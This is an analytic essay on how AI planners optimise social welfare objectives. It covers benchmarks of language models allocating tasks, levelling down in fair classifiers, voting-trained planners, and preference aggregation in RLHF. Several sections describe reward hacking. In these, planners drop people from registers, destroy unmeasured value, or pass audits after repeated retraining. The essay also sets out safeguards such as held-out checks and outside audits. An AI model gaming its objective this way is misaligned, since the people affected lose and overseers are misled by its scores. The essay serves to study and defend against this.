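Random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. Both one-sided rules beat every model, while the rule Shi and colleagues designed as a compromise came last. These results count against their claim that the product ensures an allocator cannot score highly by maximising one objective at the complete expense of the other. The efficiency rule's equality was 0.250, the same as if three recipients had shared all the tasks equally and the other nine had got none.

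The efficiency rule's lead over the best model, DeepSeek-V3, is not secure. Multiplying the two averages in the table gives 30.5 for the rule and 32.0 for the model, which reverses their order. The published scores were probably calculated by multiplying the two measures for each sequence and then averaging the products. The rule that favours whoever has had the fewest tasks comes first under both calculations.

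When return is multiplied by 1 − Gini, a large enough gain in return can outweigh extreme inequality. If k of the 12 recipients share the tasks equally, 1 − Gini equals k/12. Narrowing the group from twelve to three therefore cuts equality to a quarter, but the product still rises if the return more than quadruples. In this benchmark the efficiency rule's return was only 3.1 times that of the fewest-tasks rule, so spreading the tasks scored higher. If the recipients had differed more in ability, leaving nine of them with nothing could have scored higher instead.

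The benchmark also defines equality narrowly. In its fictional scenario, members of the town earn a commission for every task they receive, whether or not they complete it, so tasks stand in for income. A rule that hands out tasks in turn can therefore reach almost perfect equality without using any information about what the recipients need. The actual recipients are programs, and the simulation does not model any benefit to them from a task.

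The prompt asked the models to allocate work fairly and efficiently but never mentioned the product, although they saw the Gini and the return after each assignment. Their low scores therefore do not show that they tried to maximise the product and failed. They may have preferred a different balance or misjudged the recipients. Some evidence points to misjudgement. Grok 4's assignments had a correlation of 0.88 with the ability ratings it received at the start but only 0.26 with the recipients' actual returns. For DeepSeek-V3 the figures were 0.56 and 0.76. When Shi and colleagues threatened ten of the models with penalties for high inequality, equality rose by 0.08 on average and the return fell by 6.3.

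All 20 models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced many of them. For example, OpenAI has moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5, xAI from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6 and Moonshot from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3. The ranking is out of date, but the formula's weakness does not depend on which models were tested.

### Levelling down in fair classification

Classifiers, which sort people into categories such as "high risk" and "low risk", provide evidence that optimisers do make the best-off worse off. Developers often require a classifier to be as accurate as possible while treating two groups equally by some measure, such as recall, the share of true cases that the classifier finds.

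*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates the problem with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Suppose 100 people in each group will develop cancer, and the system identifies 90 of the white patients and 70 of the Black patients. Developers can relabel some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which raises the number identified to 80 but also causes more false alarms. Suppose any further increase would cause too many. A method that requires equal recall will then relabel some white patients as low risk until it identifies only 80 in that group too. Ten more white patients who will develop cancer go without follow-up care, and this does not help any Black patients.

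This happens because the objective usually includes accuracy too, and changing the labels a classifier is least certain about reduces accuracy the least. The most accurate way to close a gap is therefore to change uncertain labels in both groups, raising the lower group's recall and reducing the other's. Raising only the lower group's recall would mean changing labels that are more certain. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues that changing labels in both groups is the optimal strategy when a classifier's confidence scores are accurate.

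They tested this on introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits. With Fairlearn, they used a standard dataset of adults' incomes and enforced three measures in turn. Each time, the method closed the gap partly by levelling up (raising the disadvantaged group) and partly by levelling down (lowering the advantaged one). An example from IBM's AI Fairness 360, using German credit data, showed the same mixture.

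Dominik Zietlow and colleagues found in 2022 that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap between groups by lowering average recall for every group. None of the published methods they analysed had measured error rates on held-out data, meaning examples kept out of training. Large vision models can fit their training examples almost perfectly, so error rates on those examples reveal little. The methods may simply have made the models worse in general, narrowing the gaps as a side effect.

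Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove a related result for linear support vector machines, a common type of classifier. They treat a positive decision, such as a loan, as a benefit and define a group's welfare as the share of its members who receive one. The developer sets a limit on the disparity between groups. Whenever that limit is above zero and affects the result, the developer can tighten it in a way that leaves neither group better off. Sometimes both end up worse off. For example, approval rates might fall from 60 and 40 per cent to 45 and 35 per cent, which halves the gap. A developer who always prefers the smaller gap therefore violates the Pareto principle. However, Hu and Chen assume that a positive decision is good for whoever receives it, which is not true of a loan the borrower cannot repay.

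A loss to the better-off group is not levelling down if it allows another group to gain. If a clinic can screen only a fixed number of people, for example, it has to offer fewer places to one group to offer more to another. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that help nobody. These are easy to miss because developers usually report only the gap between groups, not each group's rate.

Their remedy is to set a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. With a minimum recall of 80 per cent, the cancer system can find 90 white and 80 Black patients without having to lower the higher figure. Like any threshold, the minimum does not reward further improvement once both groups have reached it. Sen's function, applied to the two recall rates, would still reward an improvement for either group. It scores (90, 80) at 82.5 and (80, 80) at 80.

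### Formal results on imperfect measures

The closed public service is an example of a general result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. If the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from its objective ends at its lowest possible value, because as long as any of a missing attribute remains, the robot can trade it for a little more of an attribute in its objective.

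They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system's objective includes only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and about 6.8 each of diversity and well-being.

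| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's score | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's score and the designer's total rise together until the midpoint. After that, the score keeps rising while the total falls, so early success is poor evidence that further optimisation is safe.

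In this example the loss is limited, because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss has no upper limit if a missing attribute can become bad enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, when each additional unit of an attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it takes, than the unit before.

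The same reasoning applies to people missing from the outcome vector. If a tax planner does not count migrant workers, for instance, it raises its score whenever it takes from them and gives to someone it does count. Leaving out the poorest therefore hides their poverty and also rewards the planner for making them poorer.

An objective can also fail when it includes everything people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's framework to an agent that cares about all the same attributes as people do, and finds conditions under which its objective can still be partially or fully catastrophic. In the simplest illustration, the agent most values the state that people value least, and stronger optimisation makes that state more likely. The result shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. In a milder case, the AI Economist's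 weighted sum of utilities included every agent's coins but could still reward the planner for destroying some of them.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy, meaning a stand-in for the true objective, unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy's expected score while lowering the true one. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much, so the reward is hackable. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it.

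Even that guarantee fails if the robot can randomise. Suppose it can clean the attic with probability one half and otherwise do nothing. The two-room reward ranks this above cleaning the kitchen for certain, by 0.5 to 0, while the owner prefers the clean kitchen, by 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. If the system chooses from a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither identical to the true objective nor trivial.

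Their standard is very strict, as they acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, including pairs that training would never reach. For social objectives, the theorem means that if a designer adds up beneficiaries' rewards with even slightly wrong weights, and the planner can freely trade one beneficiary's reward for another's, the objective is hackable, though the planner won't necessarily do serious harm.

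*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical standard, comparing the trained system with a base policy, such as the one already in use. A proxy may correlate well with the true objective under the base policy, but optimising it can break the correlation and produce worse results on the true objective than before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition formally, calling a correlated proxy hackable if the policy that is best for the proxy does worse on the true objective than the base policy does. The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, its method of repairing a reward with feedback prevents such hacking.

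In the example of the four taxed workers, suppose the base policy is the 50 per cent rate and lower Ginis have gone with higher welfare in the past. If welfare depends on income, a planner that minimises the Gini by moving to the 75 per cent rate fails the test, because that rate leaves everyone with less. A planner that merely chooses a less than ideal tax passes. The test matches the ordinary idea of gaming better than the strict definition does, but a policy can pass it just because the existing one is bad.

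### Safeguards

A Pareto check compares each person's outcome under a new policy with a baseline and rejects the policy if some people lose and nobody gains. It would catch the tax that leaves all four workers with less. But it can miss a large waste if even one person gains slightly. If incomes change from (10, 20, 30) to (11, 20, 20), the policy passes although 9 units have disappeared. A stricter rule that nobody may lose would catch this, but it would also forbid any redistribution from the baseline. A better test is whether another available policy would leave everyone at least as well off as the new one does, and someone better off. Here the planner could have moved 1 unit from the richest person to the poorest, giving (11, 20, 29). Checking every alternative is impossible in a large economy, but an auditor can ask where the missing income went.

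Fixing the population is the most direct protection against dropping people. The designer lists the beneficiaries at the start and keeps all of them in the score, whatever happens to their registration. If someone disappears and the planner must count their income as zero, (1, 10, 10) becomes (0, 10, 10) and the Gini rises from 0.29 to 0.33. But a person who moved away may be doing well elsewhere, and counting them as destitute would give the planner a reason to stop them from leaving. Following up people who leave is more accurate but costs more. A fixed list also doesn't settle how to count people born later, which matters if the policy runs for decades.

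Designers can also keep some measures out of training and use them only as a check. For a planner trained on income, these might include health, working hours and the use of public services. In the task-assignment benchmark, counting the recipients who got nothing would have exposed the efficiency rule at once. The check loses its value if designers keep retraining until a policy passes. Suppose a harmful policy has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If designers try 20 such policies and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Designers should record how many policies they tried and keep at least one measure for a single, final test.

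Limits on optimisation follow from the formal results. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict the policies a system can choose from or control how hard it optimises, unless they give up on optimising a reward. In the content example, stopping midway would have given the best result, but the system's own score gives no sign of when to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways around this:

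- The designer can require the robot to leave everything outside its objective unchanged. Any gain in its score is then a real gain. This would have prevented the planner from closing the public service, but it is hard to enforce for a large and partly unknown list of things.
- The designer can update the objective often, each time including the attributes that currently matter most relative to their cost. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

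In their model, combining the two gives the best possible outcome when the objective at each step covers only the attributes that matter most and least relative to their cost. This result assumes that people can tell how much each attribute matters at the moment. A tax planner's designers might learn that only after several years, so a cap on how much rates can change each year would give them time to notice a problem. However, people who are badly off under the existing policy would have to wait longer for help.

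Outside auditors can choose their measures after training has ended, when the planner can no longer adapt to them. Besides being independent of the designers, they need independent data. In Colombia's poverty census, recalculating the scores from the recorded answers did not expose the tampering, but household surveys with no benefits at stake did. An auditor who relied on a planner's own register would miss the people dropped from it and any service it did not cover. Audits can also become targets if they repeat the same published checks every year and designers keep only the policies that pass. Auditors can reduce this risk by varying some of the checks and interviewing a random sample of residents, including people not on the register.

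## Taking the objective from people's choices instead of a formula

A designer who cannot decide between welfare functions can ask the people affected. Those people can vote on what a planner does, choose a principle for it to follow, or say which of two outcomes they prefer, and the planner can learn from their answers. Someone still has to decide how to combine the answers, which again means choosing a welfare function.

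### An investment game

The fullest example is DeepMind's Democratic AI project. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to win votes in an investment game. Four people play ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Players decide how many coins to put into a common fund and keep the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and the planner divides it.

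Koster and colleagues compared the planner with three rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the share of their own coins that they contributed. If the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the other three each put in both of their coins, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

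| Rule | Payout to the richer player | Payout to each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Including the 5 coins kept back, the richer player ends the round with 9.4 coins under equal division, 13 under the libertarian rule and 7.5 under the liberal egalitarian rule. Only the libertarian rule leaves that player better off than keeping all 10, but it preserves the initial inequality. When people played under equal division, contributions fell over the rounds. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon contributed more, while the richer player's contributions stayed flat.

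### Training on votes

Training a planner directly on live players would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues built simulated ones:

1. They trained neural networks to imitate people, using about 4,000 records of earlier play.
2. They gave these virtual players a voting rule. The higher a player's payouts as a share of their endowment (the coins they receive each round), the more likely they are to vote for the planner.
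3. They trained the planner to win as many of these votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest of the hand-designed rivals.
4. They tested the result on new people, who played under two rules and then voted on which to play again for money.

The chance of playing a rule again equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting insincerely.

The sum of simulated votes is itself a welfare function, with some odd properties. Because payouts count relative to endowment, an extra coin adds about 0.17 of an expected vote if it goes to an undecided player with an endowment of 2 coins a round, but 0.035 if the endowment is 10. An extra coin adds almost nothing when a player is nearly certain to vote for or against the planner. The planner therefore has a reason to favour undecided players and neglect those nearly certain to vote against it, much as a planner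 judged by the number of poor people helps those nearest the poverty line. The formula also leaves out the coins that players keep, so a player who contributes 10 coins and gets 8 back counts as more satisfied than one who keeps all 10.

Real votes provided a check on this formula, and the learned rule won a majority against every rival.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
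| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% |
| Planner trained on self-interested simulated players | 57% |
| Human referees | 62% |

The human referees were former players who had practised for about an hour and earned 2 pounds per vote. Koster and colleagues compared them with the planner only in games with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. The planner's advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared in the most unequal games, where the planner won 47 per cent of the votes, a result statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

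The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one because it rewards players for the share of their endowment they contribute, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It also reflects an idea from luck egalitarianism, since it compensates players for an unequal start and holds them responsible for their choices.

The planner trained on self-interested simulated players shows why the human data mattered. In unequal games it paid mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the fourth. Real people in the richer position soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, and the rule lost votes even in the most unequal games. The richer player was protected by being able to withhold coins that the others needed, a protection that a minority with nothing to withhold would not have.

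### A planner trained on the total

The same group later trained a planner to maximise the total that players took home, without using votes (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*). The planner controls a pool of 200 units and gives some to each of four players every round. The players keep as much as they like and return the rest, which grows by 40 per cent and goes back into the pool, up to the limit of 200. If the pool runs out, nobody receives anything more.

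When the planner shared the pool equally, players tended to return too little and the pool collapsed. The Gini was only about 0.1, because everyone ended up with little, so a planner that minimised it would have favoured equal sharing. Sharing in proportion to what each player had just returned produced a higher total, but any player who returned nothing even once was permanently excluded, and the Gini was just under 0.4. The learned planner produced a total about 150 per cent higher than the proportional rule did, with a Gini just over 0.2.

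The planner's objective did not reward equality, but a player who receives nothing in this game has nothing to return, so permanent exclusion wastes a contributor. The planner typically excluded free riders for one to five rounds, then tempted them back with a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates this behaviour. It mixes equal and proportional shares, and the weight on equal shares is (R/200)^22, where R is the size of the pool. That weight is 0.32 when the pool holds 190 units and 0.10 when it holds 180, so the rule is close to proportional until the pool is almost full.

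In the final comparison, a retrained planner produced a higher total than the simple rule, but also a higher Gini. Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play under it again. Part of this difference in ratings may come from the instructions, which described how the simple rule worked but gave only the planner's goal.

### Choosing behind a veil

Voters in Democratic AI knew whether they were rich or poor. Rawls and Harsanyi both argued from the choices people would make without that knowledge, and experimenters can set up such choices in a laboratory. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested two of Rawls's predictions: that people behind a veil of ignorance would agree unanimously, and that they would choose to maximise the position of the worst-off.

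Small groups discussed several principles before anyone knew which income they would draw. The groups generally agreed on a principle, but few chose Rawls's. Most preferred to maximise the average income while keeping the lowest income above a set floor. Applied to the four options P = (1, 10, 40), Q = (2, 20, 20), R = (8, 10, 12) and S = (9, 9, 9), this principle selects P if the floor is 1, Q if it is 2, R if it is 8 and S if it is 9. Two groups could therefore agree on the principle but want opposite policies because they set different floors.

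Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant. In five online studies, 2,508 participants did a tree-harvesting task in groups of four, with fields of unequal quality. The assistant could either help the most disadvantaged or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

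In four of the studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose help for the worst-off. In the second study, the veil multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6, enough to turn an even split into 72 to 28. In the fifth study, participants saw charts of the outcomes, but the principles were called only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no significant effect. That study had only 235 participants, but the first was about the same size and found a large effect. The words "most disadvantaged" may have caused part of the effect in the four studies that found one.

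People who chose behind the veil to help the worst-off also tended to stand by that choice. After the harvest, participants received a new position and chose again. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen help for the worst-off behind the veil repeated that choice when it was no longer in their interest, compared with 30 per cent of those who had made it knowing their position. Among participants who had first chosen the largest harvest, those who had chosen behind the veil were no more likely to repeat their choice.

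Weidinger and colleagues attribute these choices more to concern for fairness than to caution. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices, and attitudes to risk for 6.5 per cent. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and anyone who has just voted to help the disadvantaged is likely to mention fairness. Fairness to other people can also hardly explain the veil's effect in the fourth study, in which participants knew that the other three players were computer programs.

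These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles. Anyone who wanted both a floor and a high average had to choose whichever principle seemed closer.

### Measuring inequality aversion

Surveys can also estimate ε, the inequality aversion in Atkinson's index. One method uses a thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun, who compared redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket. Respondents say how much of a transfer from a rich person to a poor one may be lost before it stops being worthwhile. In another method, respondents choose between whole societies, often on behalf of an imagined grandchild.

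The two methods can give very different values of ε. Leaky-bucket questions have tended to produce values well below 1, while choices between societies have often implied 2 or 3. If one person has twice the income of another, a respondent with ε = 0.5 accepts losing up to 29 per cent of a small transfer from the richer to the poorer, and one with ε = 3 accepts losing up to 87.5 per cent. Among the four options, P is best at ε = 0.5 and R is best at ε = 3, so the type of question asked can determine which policy is chosen.

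Risk aversion explains part of the gap. Someone who does not know where a grandchild will end up in the income distribution may choose the more equal society as insurance. *Biases in choices about fairness* cites studies which found that people who are more averse to risk also tend to be more averse to inequality. Researchers can separate the two attitudes by fixing the grandchild's income at the same level in both societies, so that only the distribution among other people differs. A designer who wants to maximise a welfare function of realised incomes needs choices made with the grandchild's income fixed in this way.

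### Arrow's theorem

Votes avoid such questions because they record only which option each person prefers, but this is also their main weakness. If the three people affected by the four options vote for whatever gives them most, Q beats each of the others by two votes to one. If the first person's outcomes in P and Q fell from 1 and 2 to 0.01 and 0.02, that person would be nearly destitute under Q, but every vote would be the same.

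Votes may also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three people choose between the income distributions A = (30, 20, 10), B = (10, 30, 20) and C = (20, 10, 30). The second and third prefer B to A, the first and third prefer C to B, and the first and second prefer A to C, so each option loses to another by two votes to one. Any welfare function that satisfies anonymity scores all three equally, since they contain the same incomes in a different order. A planner that kept changing policy to win the next vote could cycle through the three options forever.

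In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer way of counting solves the problem in general. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent social ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
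- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, always produces a ranking but breaks the third condition, since adding or removing one option can reverse the order of two others.

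Arrow's theorem does not rule out welfare functions because they use information that rankings lack, either comparisons between people or, for Nash welfare, a zero point for each person. Collecting more votes would not provide this information. Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another is not enough on its own to avoid the theorem.

Arrow's result allows exceptions when people's preferences follow a pattern. If the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own ideal, majority voting is consistent and the median voter's ideal wins. People could therefore vote on a single setting such as ε, and the planner could maximise the welfare function with the winning value. The vote would decide only how much priority to give to the worse-off, and the planner would still use the function to compare people.

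Democratic AI compared rules in pairs, so it didn't run into voting cycles, in which every rule loses to some other rule, but such cycles remain possible. In simulated tournaments, one hand-designed rule was unbeatable by the others. The learned rule then beat it, but another learned rule might beat the first. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, describes a later method that starts from a random rule and repeatedly trains a new one to win more votes than the last. After about seven rounds, it produced a rule more popular than strong human-designed ones. This method removes the need to choose rivals by hand, but the result still depends on majority rule.

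### Combining feedback on language models

Developers face the same problem when they train language models on raters' comparisons of answers. They fit utilities to these comparisons to form a reward model, then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. Pooling all the comparisons weighs raters against each other, even if nobody has chosen a welfare function.

Pooling does not reliably maximise average utility, although it is often described as averaging. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer answer X to answer Y by 3 units of utility, and 40 per cent prefer Y by 10. In the standard statistical model, the first group picks X about 95 per cent of the time and the second almost never does. X therefore wins 57 per cent of comparisons, and the pooled model gives it the higher reward, although Y is better by 2.2 units for the average user. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues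 showed in 2023 that pooled training in effect ranks answers by the Borda count. In 2025 Paul Gölz and colleagues proved that, when users disagree, standard training methods can leave average utility far below the best achievable.

In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues published MaxMin-RLHF, which replaces pooling with maximin. The method sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group and trains the language model to raise the expected reward of the group where it is lowest. The team reported large gains for minority groups without a loss for the majority. The next table shows how the choice of function matters for three invented styles of answer.

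| Style | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 1 | **7.3** | 1 |
| Detailed | 2 | 10 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Compromise | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | **6** |

Averaging selects the blunt style and maximin selects the compromise. But comparisons determine only differences in reward, so adding 10 to all of the minority's scores would fit the data equally well. The lowest scores would then be 10, 2 and 7, and maximin would select the blunt style. The result therefore depends on where each reward model's scale begins, which is set by convention. It also depends on how the developer draws the groups, because a small minority inside a larger group has no score of its own.

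*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate reward model to each "teacher" who gives feedback and trains a set of policies, each with different weights on the teachers. The people involved then choose a policy from the finished set; the method never learns the weights from feedback. In simulated control tasks, including robot movement, it outperformed the alternatives tested. The set of policies shows designers the available trade-offs before they commit to one, but teachers who disagree about which policy to use still have to vote or bargain.

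### Majorities, samples and wording

Koster and colleagues argue that voting relieves AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, of the burden of choosing an objective. It removes only part of that burden, since Koster's team still chose majority rule, the voters, the rivals and the formula for simulated votes. Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must decide which groups to sample and which welfare function combines their preferences.

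A majority can also vote for an unfair policy. In Democratic AI the disadvantaged players always outnumbered the advantaged one, so majority rule tended to favour redistribution. With three rich players and one poor one, the same training might have produced a policy that neglected the poor player. Koster and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest adding protection for minorities to the objective, as many countries do in law. This is sensible, but the protection cannot come from the vote it limits, and a designer who adds a minimum payout is again writing part of a welfare function.

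The samples are also narrow. Participants in Democratic AI and the common-pool study came from the United Kingdom and the United States, and the first three veil studies recruited only in the United Kingdom. Players also received their coins or fields by chance. People may accept more redistribution of what they were given by chance than of income they earned, so these results provide little evidence about taxes on earnings.

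Better sampling can reduce the first problem. Tacchetti and colleagues mention choosing participants by lot, selecting stakeholders carefully and letting people deliberate, since counting votes leaves out the discussion and institutions that democracies rely on. The effect of wording is harder to remove, because every question has to describe the options. A designer can at least put the same choice in several ways, as a leaky bucket, a choice between societies and a choice behind a veil, and train a planner on each set of answers. The wording matters little if the resulting policies are similar, but if they differ as much as P and R do, the designer has to make a moral judgement about which question was the right one to ask, because people's answers don't determine that.
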